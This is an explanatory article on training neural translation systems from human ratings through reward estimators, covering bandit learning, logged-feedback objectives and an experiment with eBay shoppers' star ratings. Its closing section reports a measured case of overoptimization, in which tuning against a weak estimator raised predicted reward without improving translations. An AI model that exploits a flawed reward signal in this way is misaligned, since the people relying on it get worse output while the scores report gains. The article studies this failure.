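# Reward estimators trained on small sets of human translation ratings

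## How a translation system can learn from ratings

A reward estimator is a model that predicts how a person would rate a machine's output. In machine translation, it takes a sentence and a candidate translation and returns a predicted rating. Researchers build one because people can rate only a small number of translations, while a system that learns from ratings needs scores for many. In 2018, a group at Heidelberg University tried the idea twice with real human judgements. The first attempt, made with eBay, used star ratings from the site's users and failed. The second used ratings of 800 translations and gained about one point on BLEU, a standard automatic score for translation. Chatbot developers use the same component, called a reward model, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

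### Training on references

A neural translation model assigns a probability, written p_θ(y|x), to each possible translation y of a source sentence x, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) describe the standard design in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. The network's encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder produces the translation word by word. At each position, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the preceding words. The probability of the whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities, so a three-word translation whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18.

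The number of possible translations grows exponentially with sentence length, so no system can score them all. Instead, a system usually keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and extends those, a procedure called beam search.

Developers normally train such a model on references, which are translations written by people. They use maximum likelihood, which adjusts θ to raise the sum of log p_θ(y|x) over all pairs of a source sentence and its reference. At each position, training raises the probability of the word the human translator chose and lowers the total probability of the other words, since the probabilities add up to one. A 20-word reference therefore supplies 20 separate corrections. The method needs a lot of data. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*,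 used 5.9 million sentence pairs to train the general German–English model for the 800-translation experiment.

### What a rating costs and what it leaves out

Reference translations are expensive because skilled bilinguals have to write them. Even correcting a machine translation is slow. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006), annotators edited machine output until it was fluent and had the right meaning. This took an average of 3 to 7 minutes per sentence, even though the annotators could see human translations of the same sentence. Someone who reads both languages can rate a translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) with one click.

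A rating carries far less information than a reference translation. A rating of 2 for a 20-word sentence does not show which words were wrong or what should replace them. When a model trains on such a rating, every word gets the same credit or blame, whether or not it was correct. Ratings are also less stable than references, because most sentences have many correct translations and readers judge them differently.

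Ratings also cover only the translations that users see. A user of a translation service reads one output and may rate it, but will not rate ten alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback: the system gets a score for the translation it showed, but no correct translation and no scores for alternatives. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, since a player who pulls one arm learns only what that arm pays. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 essay by Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University, compares the system to a translation student whose teacher mostly comments on how good the work is. The student has to improve without seeing the correct version or knowing how a different attempt would have been judged.

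### BLEU, sentence-BLEU and TER

Researchers use automatic scores that compare the output with references to check whether any of this training works. BLEU, which a team at IBM introduced in 2002, counts overlapping word sequences. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) explains how to calculate it. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, one computes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated word counts at most as often as it appears in the reference, so a system cannot raise its score by writing "the the the". BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Output that is too long needs no penalty because the extra words already lower the shares. The score lies between 0 and 1, but papers usually print it as a percentage,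 so "one BLEU point" means one point out of 100.

Translation edit rate (TER) measures the work needed to repair the output, so a lower score is better. It is the smallest number of edits that turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words of any length to another place.

An example from Snover and colleagues illustrates both scores. The reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine translation is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". For TER, turning the translation into the reference takes 4 edits, which are moving "this week", replacing two words to get "Saudi Arabia" and inserting "American". Dividing by the 13 reference words gives 31%. For BLEU, 10 of the translation's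 12 single words match, all except "Saudis" and one "the". So do 6 of the 11 pairs, 3 of the 10 triples and 1 of the 9 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.351. Because the translation is one word shorter than the reference, this mean is multiplied by a penalty factor of 0.92, giving a final score of 32.3%.

Snover and colleagues point out that both are poor marks for a fluent sentence that lacks only the word "American". BLEU does better over many sentences, where such errors in scoring average out. When Papineni and colleagues compared three translation systems and two human translators on Chinese–English text, BLEU correlated at 0.96 with the judgements of bilingual raters. That result concerns the ranking of whole systems, which BLEU is meant to do by pooling its counts over an entire test set.

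Sentence-BLEU applies the same calculation to a single sentence, where changing one word can reduce the score to zero. In the example, the only matching four-word sequence is "information published in the". If the system had written "printed" instead of "published", the last of the four shares would have been zero, and so would the whole score. Researchers therefore smooth sentence-BLEU, for instance by replacing a zero count with a small number. They often use it in place of a human rating in simulations. It is free but needs a reference.

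### Maximising expected reward

Maximum likelihood training cannot use ratings, because it only raises the probability of reference translations. To learn from ratings, researchers instead train the model to maximize its expected reward. Let r(y) be the reward for a translation y, for example its rating rescaled to between 0 and 1. The expected reward is the average of r(y) over the translations the model itself produces, each weighted by its probability. This is the usual goal in reinforcement learning, where the translation model would be called the "policy".

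Improving the average takes a gradient, the direction in which to change θ. The exact gradient is a sum over all possible translations, far too many to compute. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by the translation's own probability. The sum then becomes an average over the model's own output, and a few samples are enough to approximate it:

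∇ E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) · ∇ log p_θ(y|x) ]

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ and E for the average over source sentences and over translations drawn from the model. The term ∇ log p_θ(y|x) is the direction in which θ must move to make translation y more probable. Each round of training draws a translation at random according to the model's probabilities, obtains a reward for it and moves θ in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. The reward can come from any source of numbers, such as a formula or a person giving star ratings.

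Kreutzer (2020) explains in her Heidelberg doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, that if the model samples the reference translation and receives a reward of 1, the update is the same as in ordinary maximum likelihood training. If the reward is 0, the model doesn't change.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, training pushes up the probability of every sampled translation, though less for bad ones than for good ones. The model still learns to prefer the good ones in the long run, since the probabilities have to add up to one and a gain for one translation is a loss for the rest. But each update rests on a few random draws, so a mediocre translation that is drawn often can become more probable than a good one that has not been drawn yet. The common remedy is to subtract a running average of past rewards from each new reward. If the average is 0.6, a translation with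 a reward of 0.8 counts as +0.2 and becomes more probable, while one with 0.3 counts as −0.3 and becomes less probable. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient correct on average, because an equal push on all translations cancels out, and it makes individual updates less erratic. In their paper on the eBay ratings, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) found the subtraction particularly helpful when the rewards were noisy or came from a weak estimator.

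### Starting from a model of general text

REINFORCE would not work on an untrained model. Almost every random string of words is worthless as a translation, so the rewards would all be close to zero and too similar to distinguish better strings from worse ones. Researchers therefore first train the model with maximum likelihood until most of its samples are reasonable translations, then use rewards to improve it further.

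Learning from ratings suits a common practical problem. References exist in bulk for parliamentary debates, news commentary and patents, but people often want to translate other kinds of text. A model trained on one kind of text does worse on another, which has its own vocabulary and style, and there may be no references for the new kind. Adjusting an existing model to new material is known as domain adaptation, and ratings are a natural thing to try when references are missing but readers can rate sample translations.

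Both 2018 experiments had this form. The eBay model translated from English to Spanish and was trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from public collections, which contained no product titles. It had to adapt to product titles, most of which are strings of keywords. In the 800-translation experiment, a German–English model trained on data from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation had to adapt to TED talks.

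### From a few ratings to a reward estimator

REINFORCE needs a reward for every translation it draws, and it keeps drawing new ones because each update changes which translations the model is likely to produce. Both 2018 experiments drew five translations per source sentence when training on samples. The TED training data contains 153,000 sentences, so one pass over a collection of that size would require 765,000 rewards. Human raters cannot supply rewards that fast. A company would also not want to show its customers randomly drawn translations, because many would be worse than the system's best output.

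One alternative to sampling is to tune the model only on translations that people have rated, weighting each by its rating. This direct learning from logged ratings uses each rating exactly as the rater gave it, but it samples no new translations, and a few hundred ratings cover only a tiny part of what the model could produce.

The other option is to train a second model, called a reward estimator and written r̂. People first rate a limited set of translations. The estimator takes a source sentence and a translation and predicts a rating, and training reduces the gap between its prediction and the rating that people gave. The trained estimator then replaces the raters. The translation model samples a translation, the estimator scores it immediately, and REINFORCE uses the score as the reward. Unlike BLEU, the estimator does not need a reference translation for the sentence it scores, so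 it can be used in domains that have no reference translations.

Kreutzer and colleagues, in the paper on the 800 translations, expected this to help because it splits the task and starts with an easier problem. Predicting one number for a finished translation should take fewer examples than learning to translate better directly from the ratings. That is plausible, but it depends on the estimator being right about translations that no one has rated, and it can fail in two ways.

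An estimator overfits when it fits its few training ratings but predicts poorly on new translations. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected overfitting in the 800-translation experiment because the estimators' scores agreed only weakly with TER on translations outside the training set.

Overoptimization occurs when training the translation model against the estimator raises the model's estimated reward while the true quality of its translations stalls or falls. Kreutzer and colleagues report that one tuned system in the eBay experiment gained 1.49 points of estimated reward but none in BLEU, because the estimator gave high scores to translations with major faults.

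Researchers can check for overfitting before tuning by comparing the estimator's predictions with ratings held back from its training. This check can miss overoptimization, because tuning moves the translation model towards whatever the estimator scores highly, including bad translations that it overrates. If these are rare in the original system's output, they will hardly affect a test on that output, but they may become common after tuning. This is more likely with an overfitted estimator, which makes more mistakes that tuning can reinforce. To detect overoptimization, researchers have to judge the tuned system's translations by some other means, such as human readers or BLEU against references.

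## Learning from simulated ratings, 2016–2017

Before the 2018 experiments, researchers studied learning from translation ratings without human raters. They took sentences that already had reference translations, scored the system's output against the references with a formula such as sentence-BLEU, and gave the system only the score. Kreutzer writes in her thesis that no earlier work had applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to machine translation. The simulations produced the training objectives that the Heidelberg group later tried on real ratings, including one with a reward estimator.

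### One score per sentence

In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a system to rerank candidate translations with 1 − BLEU as its only feedback. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) then analysed several versions of the procedure. The system learned online, adjusting its parameters after each scored translation, before the next source sentence arrived.

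Both papers used statistical translation systems, the type that preceded neural ones. Such a system describes each candidate translation by a list of features and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. Sokolov and colleagues adapted a French–English system trained on European Parliament debates to news commentary. Its BLEU rose from 26.5 to 26.7 after 370,000 scored translations, while a system trained on references from the news domain reached 28.3. A version that learned from pairwise preferences reached 27.3 after 115,000 comparisons, in which the simulated rater reported only which of two translations had the higher sentence-BLEU.

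Neural systems gained much more. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the French–English experiment in 2017 with a neural model and a close relative of sentence-BLEU called gGLEU. This score is the smaller of two shares: the share of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. The largest gains were 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary, from 27.20 to 31.28, and 5.89 points on TED talks, from 24.35 to 30.24. Tuning the same model on the news references gave 33.31, so the scores alone recovered about two thirds of what the references could add. Without subtracting the running average of past rewards, the gains fell to 2.89 and 4.18 points. The news model tuned on scores lost about 2 BLEU points on parliamentary debates, while the model tuned on references lost more than 4. Pairwise preferences, which had worked best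 for the statistical system, added at most 1.79 points on news and nothing significant on TED talks.

The best news model used about 755,000 simulated scores for a collection of 40,000 sentences, or nearly 19 scored translations per sentence. Kreutzer acknowledges in her thesis that these online methods would need impractically many rounds of feedback from real users.

A 2017 competition, described in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017), did not allow repeated passes over the data. Amazon and Heidelberg University sent the competing systems 1.3 million German product descriptions, one at a time. Each system could submit one English translation per description and received its sentence-BLEU score. Many reference translations were loose because Amazon's editors had rewritten the text for readability, so an accurate literal translation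 could score badly.

Over the whole run, a neural system that did not learn from the scores averaged 0.171 per sentence, and the same system with online learning averaged 0.183. The best entry, from the University of Maryland, averaged 0.191. That entry relied mainly on selecting existing training data that resembled product text and hardly used the scores. A neural model trained on the hidden references averaged 0.60. The averages put learning systems at a disadvantage because they include the poor translations these systems try while learning. The Maryland report, *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017), found that reinforcement learning made the team's model worse at first, through this exploration, and then gradually improved it.

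One entry, from a team at the French laboratory LIMSI, contained an early reward estimator. The team fitted a linear regression to predict a translation's score and used the predictions to choose among candidates. The entry does not appear in the table of total scores, which covers only completed runs.

### A critic and three kinds of noise

A formula scores translations much more consistently than a person does. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) pointed out that earlier work had assumed that a rater's scores were exactly the quantity the system should improve. They kept sentence-BLEU as the "true" rating but distorted it before the system received it.

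Their learning method, advantage actor-critic, adds a second neural network called the critic. The critic reads the source sentence and the words translated so far, and predicts the rating that the finished translation will get. The translation model, or actor, samples a complete translation and receives one rating R. For each word, the algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction V, made just before that word, and uses the difference as the reward:

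update for word t = (R − V(words before t)) · ∇ log p_θ(word t | words before t, x)

Suppose a translation is rated 0.6. If the critic predicted 0.4 before the first word, the algorithm gives that word a score of +0.2 and makes it more probable. If the critic predicted 0.7 before the fifth word, that word scores −0.1 and becomes less probable, because the rating was lower than the critic predicted from the first four words. After each translation, the algorithm also adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the rating and the critic's prediction at every position.

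This critic and a reward estimator are both networks that predict ratings. A reward estimator scores a finished translation, and its prediction replaces the rater's score. The critic instead predicts how well an unfinished translation will turn out on average if the current model completes it. That average changes as the model improves, so the critic has to be trained throughout tuning. The critic makes the updates less random, as the running average of past rewards does in simpler methods, but it saves no ratings because every update still needs R from the rater.

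Errors in the critic and the reward estimator also have different effects. The critic makes its prediction before the model picks the next word, so the prediction shifts the reward equally for every possible word, and these shifts cancel out on average. A bad critic therefore makes learning slower and more erratic without changing its goal, while a bad reward estimator changes the goal, which can lead to overoptimization. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train a reward estimator for video games and simulated robots.

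Nguyen and colleagues had first tried a critic whose predictions replaced the rating in the update. It estimated the final reward for every possible next word, but they could not get reasonable results with it. They explain that such a critic often overestimates the reward for words the model rarely chooses, and that they had neither references nor word-by-word rewards to correct it.

Their main experiments used TED talks translated from German and Chinese into English. They trained each system on about 190,000 reference translations, then gave it one pass over about 165,000 sentences with only ratings. With undistorted ratings, average sentence-BLEU during that pass rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. But more than 95% of these sentences had already occurred in the reference training, so the results on unseen test sentences are more informative. BLEU on the test sentences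 rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese, while one more pass of ordinary training on references would have added 1.48 and 1.18.

They then distorted the ratings in three ways, starting from a true score s between 0 and 1:

- **Coarse ratings.** People give stars or thumbs rather than decimals, so the simulation rounded s to the nearest multiple of 1/g. With g = 5, which allows six different ratings, the system learned as well as from exact scores. With g = 1, where every translation gets either 0 or 1, it still gained at least one point.
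- **Variable ratings.** Two people often rate the same translation differently. To find out by how much, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 sentences that several crowd workers each had rated on a 100-point scale. Raters agreed about very good and very bad translations and disagreed in the middle. The fitted standard deviation is about 33 points for a translation with a mean rating of 50, but only 7 for one with a mean of 90. The simulation added random noise of this size to s. At the full human level of variance, the gain shrank by about 30%. At a fifth of that variance, it did not shrink.
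- **Skewed ratings.** Some raters are harsh and others generous. The simulation replaced s with s^ρ, where ρ above 1 makes the rater harsher. Most values of ρ left at least 90% of the gain. The main exception was ρ = 4, which turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008 and cost the Chinese system 35% of its gain.

These results are encouraging about sloppy raters, but the simulated noise is mild in that a worse translation never gets a higher average rating than a better one. Rounding and skewing never reverse the order of two translations, and the random noise averages out to zero. Real users may consistently prefer a fluent translation with the wrong meaning, and averaging won't correct that. The simulated noise also didn't depend on the source sentence, although some sentences are surely harder to judge than others. Averaging also takes many ratings. The systems here received about 165,000, far more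 than a small rating project could collect.

### Learning from a fixed log

Online learning is also a poor fit for commercial translation services, because a company wants to test a new system before customers see it. The company can easily collect a log of source sentences, the translation its current system gave for each, and users' ratings. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, asked whether a new system could learn from such a log alone.

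Logs are biased towards translations that the old system preferred. If the old system had drawn its translations at random, one could correct for this by dividing each rating by the probability with which the system drew that translation. Rare translations would then count for more. A commercial system normally outputs only its most probable translation, so that probability is always 1 and the division changes nothing. This leaves direct learning from logged ratings, which the paper calls deterministic propensity matching (DPM). For a log of n translations y_t with ratings r_t, training maximises

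V = (1/n) Σ_t r_t · p_t

where p_t is short for p_θ(y_t|x_t), the probability that the new system gives to the logged translation.

The objective V gives good translations more weight than bad ones, but because ratings are never negative, raising any p_t cannot lower V. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that V reaches its maximum when every logged translation with a positive rating has a probability of 1, including the bad ones.

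A log might contain translations of two different source sentences, one rated 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the new system gives both a probability of 1, V is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. If it gives the bad translation a probability of 0 instead, V falls to 0.45. The objective therefore rewards the system for keeping a translation with a low rating. In online learning, better translations of the same source would eventually appear and take probability away from the bad one. This log has only one translation per source, and probabilities add up to one separately for each source, so the two logged translations don't compete.

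The remedy is to make them compete. Lawrence and colleagues divide each probability by the average probability of all logged translations, which turns V into a weighted average of the ratings:

V_R = Σ_t r_t · p_t / Σ_t p_t

If both translations in the example have a probability of 1, V_R is 1.0/2 = 0.5. If the bad one drops to 0.2, V_R rises to (0.9 + 0.02)/1.2 = 0.77, and if it drops to 0, V_R reaches 0.9. The derivative of V_R with respect to p_t is (r_t − V_R)/Σp, so training raises a translation's probability only if its rating is above the current weighted average, V_R. When both probabilities are equal, this average is 0.5 and the two ratings act like +0.4 and −0.4.

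Renormalising stops the system from learning bad translations, but Lawrence and colleagues prove that the new objective can also lead it to abandon good ones. In the example, V_R equals 0.9 as soon as the bad translation has a probability of 0, whether the good one has a probability of 1 or 0.01. If the log also contains a translation of another sentence, rated 0.8, keeping it alongside the best one pulls the average below 0.9, for instance to 0.85 if both have the same probability. The objective is therefore highest when the system abandons a good translation because a different sentence has a slightly better one. Stopping the training early can prevent the extreme case, but it can't control where the freed probability goes. Once the system gives up a logged translation, it must produce something else for that source sentence, and the log has no rating for anything else.

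### The doubly controlled objective

A reward estimator can fill this gap by scoring translations that nobody has rated. Lawrence and colleagues trained a regression model r̂ on the log and built it into the objective.

One could rely on the estimator entirely and maximise the expected estimated reward, Σ_y r̂(x_t,y) · p_θ(y|x_t), which covers every possible translation y of a logged source. The drawback is that all of the estimator's errors would enter the training. For logged translations, however, the true rating is available, so the error is simply r_t − r̂(x_t,y_t). The doubly controlled objective (DC) adds this error back as a correction:

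V_DC = (1/n) Σ_t [ Σ_y r̂(x_t,y) · p_θ(y|x_t) + (r_t − r̂(x_t,y_t)) · p̄_t ]

Here p̄_t is the renormalised probability, p_t divided by its average over the log. If the estimator predicts the logged ratings perfectly, the correction disappears. If it predicts 0 for everything, only the renormalised objective V_R is left. The name refers to the two methods used to control learning, the renormalisation and the estimator.

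In the example, training now favors alternatives with higher estimated rewards when the system moves probability away from the translation rated 0.1. Suppose the estimator scores one alternative at 0.6 and another at 0.05. Moving a probability of 0.5 to the first adds 0.3 to the estimated reward for that source, while moving it to the second adds only 0.025. The correction term covers only the logged translation, so the first alternative is really better only if the estimator ranks the two correctly.

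A refinement multiplies r̂ by a constant ĉ wherever it appears. The best ĉ minimizes the variance of r − ĉ·r̂, which is Var(r) + ĉ²·Var(r̂) − 2ĉ·Cov(r, r̂). Setting the derivative to zero gives ĉ = Cov(r, r̂)/Var(r̂), so an estimator that follows the ratings closely gets more weight than one that is mostly noise.

Lawrence and colleagues tested this on statistical translation systems. They translated 122,000 sentences from TED talks and 30,000 from news commentary, logged the most probable translation of each and used sentence-BLEU as the rating. Their estimator was a random forest, which averages the predictions of several decision trees, in this case 10. It took the translation system's own features as input. To keep the sum over translations manageable, they used only the 1,000 most probable candidates for each source. The changes in BLEU on the test sets were:

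| | German–English, TED talks | French–English, news |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system (BLEU) | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Renormalised objective, no estimator | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| DC with ĉ = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| DC with fitted ĉ | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The estimator tripled the gain on TED talks but added only 0.19 points on news. Logging randomly drawn translations instead of the most probable ones raised the TED gain of DC with ĉ = 1 from 1.41 to 2.04 points, but did not significantly change the other results. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that varied source sentences provide some of the exploration, because the same phrase appears in many contexts and the old system translates it differently across them.

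The estimator was inaccurate for single translations. In cross-validation, its predictions missed the true sentence-BLEU by an average of 15 points out of 100 on TED talks and 11 on news, although the errors nearly cancelled out over the whole log. It also did badly at forecasting the BLEU of a different system from 10,000 logged translations. With ĉ = 1, the forecasts were 8 points too high on TED talks and 6.6 too high on news, which Lawrence and colleagues attributed to a tendency of random forests to overestimate. Overestimation does little harm to tuning if it is about the same for every translation, because adding a constant to r̂ leaves their ranking unchanged, but it would do serious harm if some bad translations were overestimated more than good ones.

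The simulation also made the estimator's task easier than it would be with people. The estimator was trained to predict sentence-BLEU scores, which are very close to the BLEU metric used in the final test. It also had at least 30,000 ratings without any human disagreement.

Renormalising requires the probabilities of a large part of the log at once. Lawrence and colleagues processed 10,000 or 30,000 sentences per update, which would need too much memory with a neural translation model. They had not resolved this problem at the end of 2017, a few months before the eBay experiment applied these objectives to a neural system and real star ratings.

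## An estimator trained on eBay star ratings, early 2018

In early 2018, shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could rate machine translations of English product titles. When a shopper hovered over a translated title, the site showed the English original and asked the shopper to rate the translation out of five stars. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues used a log of these ratings in the first attempt to tune a neural translation system on feedback from real users. Kreutzer ran the experiments as an eBay intern.

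### The shoppers' ratings

The log contains about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Only 34% of the titles had more than one rating, and for these the researchers averaged the ratings. They then rescaled all the results to between 0 and 1. The ratings were mostly high, with 40,064 titles (58%) averaging five stars.

The researchers received only aggregated ratings, so they could not tell which ones came from the same person. This meant they could not correct for harsh or generous raters or remove careless ones. Shoppers also had no instructions on what three or four stars meant.

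The translations in the log came from eBay's production system, but the researchers wanted to improve a different system, the English–Spanish model trained on public text without any product titles. The estimator would therefore learn from one system's translations and score another's.

### The check against bilingual annotators

To find out whether the stars measured translation quality, Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual annotators re-rate a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. Unlike the shoppers, the annotators had written instructions. One star meant that an error could mislead a buyer about the product, four meant that the translation contained all the information even if it was clumsy, and five meant that it was also fluent. The annotators' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (Spearman's ρ was −0.05, where 1 means that two sets of ratings put the titles in the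 same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated).

The annotators hardly agreed with each other either. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.12, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This measure treats the star levels as unrelated categories, so it counts four stars versus five as the same disagreement as one versus five, and it probably understates their agreement. But titles of this kind are hard to judge because most are strings of keywords, and it is often unclear which word modifies which.

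Three other annotators marked whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings. κ was 0.45, and the majority accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. This sample was also balanced, so it presumably contained a larger share of low ratings than the log does. The share of acceptable ratings in the whole log is therefore probably above 42.3%.

Shoppers and annotators disagreed about the translation of a title for bean seeds, "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". Shoppers rated it 1.0 on average, while annotators rated it 4.66. The annotators were rather generous, since the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and breaks up the variety name "Purple King". Still, the translation alone can't easily explain a one-star average. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the photo,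 the product or the purchase experience, and that some may have given bad ratings out of malice.

### The estimator

The estimator is a convolutional neural network adapted from a design for classifying sentences. It represents each word of the English title and the Spanish translation as a vector, or list of numbers. The researchers copied these vectors from the baseline translation model and adjusted them further in training. The network pads both texts to 60 positions, joins their vectors and slides a set of filters along the result. Each filter covers a window of 2 to 15 neighbouring positions and produces a high number where the words match a pattern it learned in training. There are 100 filters for each window width, 1,400 in total, and the network keeps only the highest number from each. A final layer turns these 1,400 numbers into one predicted rating. Deeper networks and recurrent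 ones, which read a text word by word, did worse.

The researchers trained the estimator on 62,470 titles and held back the other 6,942 for validation. Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. To offset the surplus of five-star titles, they sorted the ratings in each batch of 30 titles into ten ranges and weighted each title by the inverse of the number of titles in its range. If 20 titles in a batch had five stars and one had one star, the one-star title counted 20 times as much as each five-star title. This gave the rare low ratings more influence on training, but the annotators mostly rejected those ratings.

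For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on simulated ratings. They took product titles with reference translations, had the baseline system translate them and used sentence-BLEU as the rating, with 60,000 titles for training. Some settings differed, such as the number of filters, but Kreutzer and colleagues say that these differences do not explain the gap in the validation results:

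| | Shoppers' stars | Simulated sentence-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the true rating | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Spearman correlation with the true rating | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Average error for a single title | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Gap between average prediction and average rating | 0.0065 | 0.0055 |

The predictions can account for 78% of the variation in sentence-BLEU and 1.5% of the variation in star ratings, as measured by the squared Pearson correlation. On the star ratings, the estimator got the overall average almost exactly right, but its predictions for individual titles were off by 0.32 on average, or about 1.3 stars.

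### Why the predictions stayed near the mean

A network that predicts roughly the average for every title produces this pattern, and training on squared error favours such predictions when the ratings are noisy. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between ten translations, and shoppers rated six of them 1.0, two 0.5 and two 0. Predicting 1.0 for all ten would be correct for six, but give an average squared error of (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.25. Predicting the mean, 0.7, matches none of the ratings but reduces the average squared error to 0.16, the lowest possible with a single number. The real estimator's squared error on the validation titles was also 0.16.

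Weighting rare ratings more heavily only changes the value of this compromise. If the three groups in the example count equally, the best prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.5, but it is still the same for all ten translations.

Kreutzer and colleagues blame both the variance and the skew of the star ratings, and point out that the sentence-BLEU scores were roughly normally distributed. The variance is probably the bigger problem. A network can learn skewed ratings if they depend on the text, for instance if the two translations with a rating of 0 both contain an untranslated noun. Sentence-BLEU depends only on the translation and its reference. A shopper's stars may depend on a photo or a late parcel, and the network has no information about either.

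### Damaging the translations on purpose

Kreutzer also tested how the estimator responds to bad translations. She took the baseline system's translations of the test titles, which had an average estimated reward of 53.93 out of 100, and damaged them in several ways. She then compared the change in estimated reward with the changes in BLEU and TER.

Shuffling the words of every translation cut BLEU from 28.38 to 4.87 and raised TER to 78.87, but the estimated reward fell by only 0.6 points. Deleting the translations reduced BLEU to zero, but the estimated reward was still 28.89, more than half of what the real translations had received. Replacing each translated title with the English original lowered BLEU and worsened TER, but slightly raised the estimated reward.

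The filters cover several neighbouring words, so a network of this kind can in principle detect a scrambled title. But a production system rarely outputs scrambled or empty titles, so the log would have contained hardly any ratings from which the network could learn how much shoppers dislike them. The skew made this harder still, because most of the translations in the training data had high ratings. Kreutzer concluded that the estimator's predictions were too optimistic to separate good translations from bad ones. In hindsight, she thought it might have been better to train it to rank translations or to classify them as good or bad.

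### Tuning on the ratings

The researchers tuned the baseline system with direct learning from logged ratings and with the doubly controlled objective (DC), which adds the estimator. Both methods needed changes to work with a neural system. Lawrence and colleagues had proposed renormalising probabilities over the whole log, but a neural model would have to process all of it again for every update, so Kreutzer and colleagues renormalised within each batch of 30 titles. They also replaced the probability of a translation, which is the product of its word probabilities, with their geometric mean. For ten words with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is about 0.001, while the geometric mean is 0.5 regardless of the title's length.

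The third change was to subtract a running average from the rewards, which altered the design of DC. The original objective weights each logged translation by the estimator's error, r − r̂, whereas the eBay version used r − r̄, where r̄ is the average logged rating. It then sampled five translations per title and weighted each by its estimated reward minus the average estimate. The researchers kept training the estimator on the log during tuning, but its errors on logged titles no longer produced an offsetting term in the objective.

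They tested the tuned systems on 1,000 product titles with reference translations. They also ran the same methods on simulated ratings, for which they used 62,162 titles with references and sentence-BLEU:

| | BLEU, stars | TER, stars | BLEU, simulated | TER, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.38 | 57.58 | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Direct learning | 28.19 | 57.80 | 30.19 | 56.28 |
| Direct learning, shuffled ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 | 28.20 | 57.89 |
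| DC | 28.41 ± 0.85 | 64.25 ± 1.66 | 31.11 ± 0.34 | 55.05 ± 0.02 |

The shuffled runs serve as a control, using the same translations and ratings but assigning the ratings to the translations at random. Any advantage of the unshuffled run must therefore come from pairing each translation with its own rating. This pairing added about two BLEU points when the ratings were simulated, but nothing when they were the shoppers' stars.

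DC on star ratings left the average BLEU unchanged, but the two runs differed by more than a point, with one above the baseline and one below it. TER worsened by 6.67 points, which is roughly three more edits for every four titles, since the reference titles average about 11 words.

With simulated ratings, the estimator clearly helped. DC gained 2.73 BLEU points over the baseline, against 1.81 for direct learning. A system that learned online, with a true sentence-BLEU score for every translation it sampled, reached 31.78. The estimator closed more than half of the gap between learning from a fixed log and learning from fresh scores. When the researchers repeated the simulation on public French–English news data, direct learning gained nothing and DC gained 0.65 points. The neural version of the method worked with clean ratings, though its gain depended on the material.

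### Higher estimated reward, no better translations

With the star ratings, DC raised the average estimated reward of the system's translations by 1.49 points from the baseline's 53.93, compared with 0.04 points for direct learning. But BLEU stalled and TER got worse, which makes this an early measured case of overoptimization. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the estimator greatly overrated translations with major faults, and they advised against optimising its score directly.

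A gain of 1.49 points corresponds to only about 0.06 stars, but it is more than twice the drop in this estimator's score when every title is scrambled. When an estimator gives nearly the same score to everything, small differences between its scores can reflect very large differences in quality.

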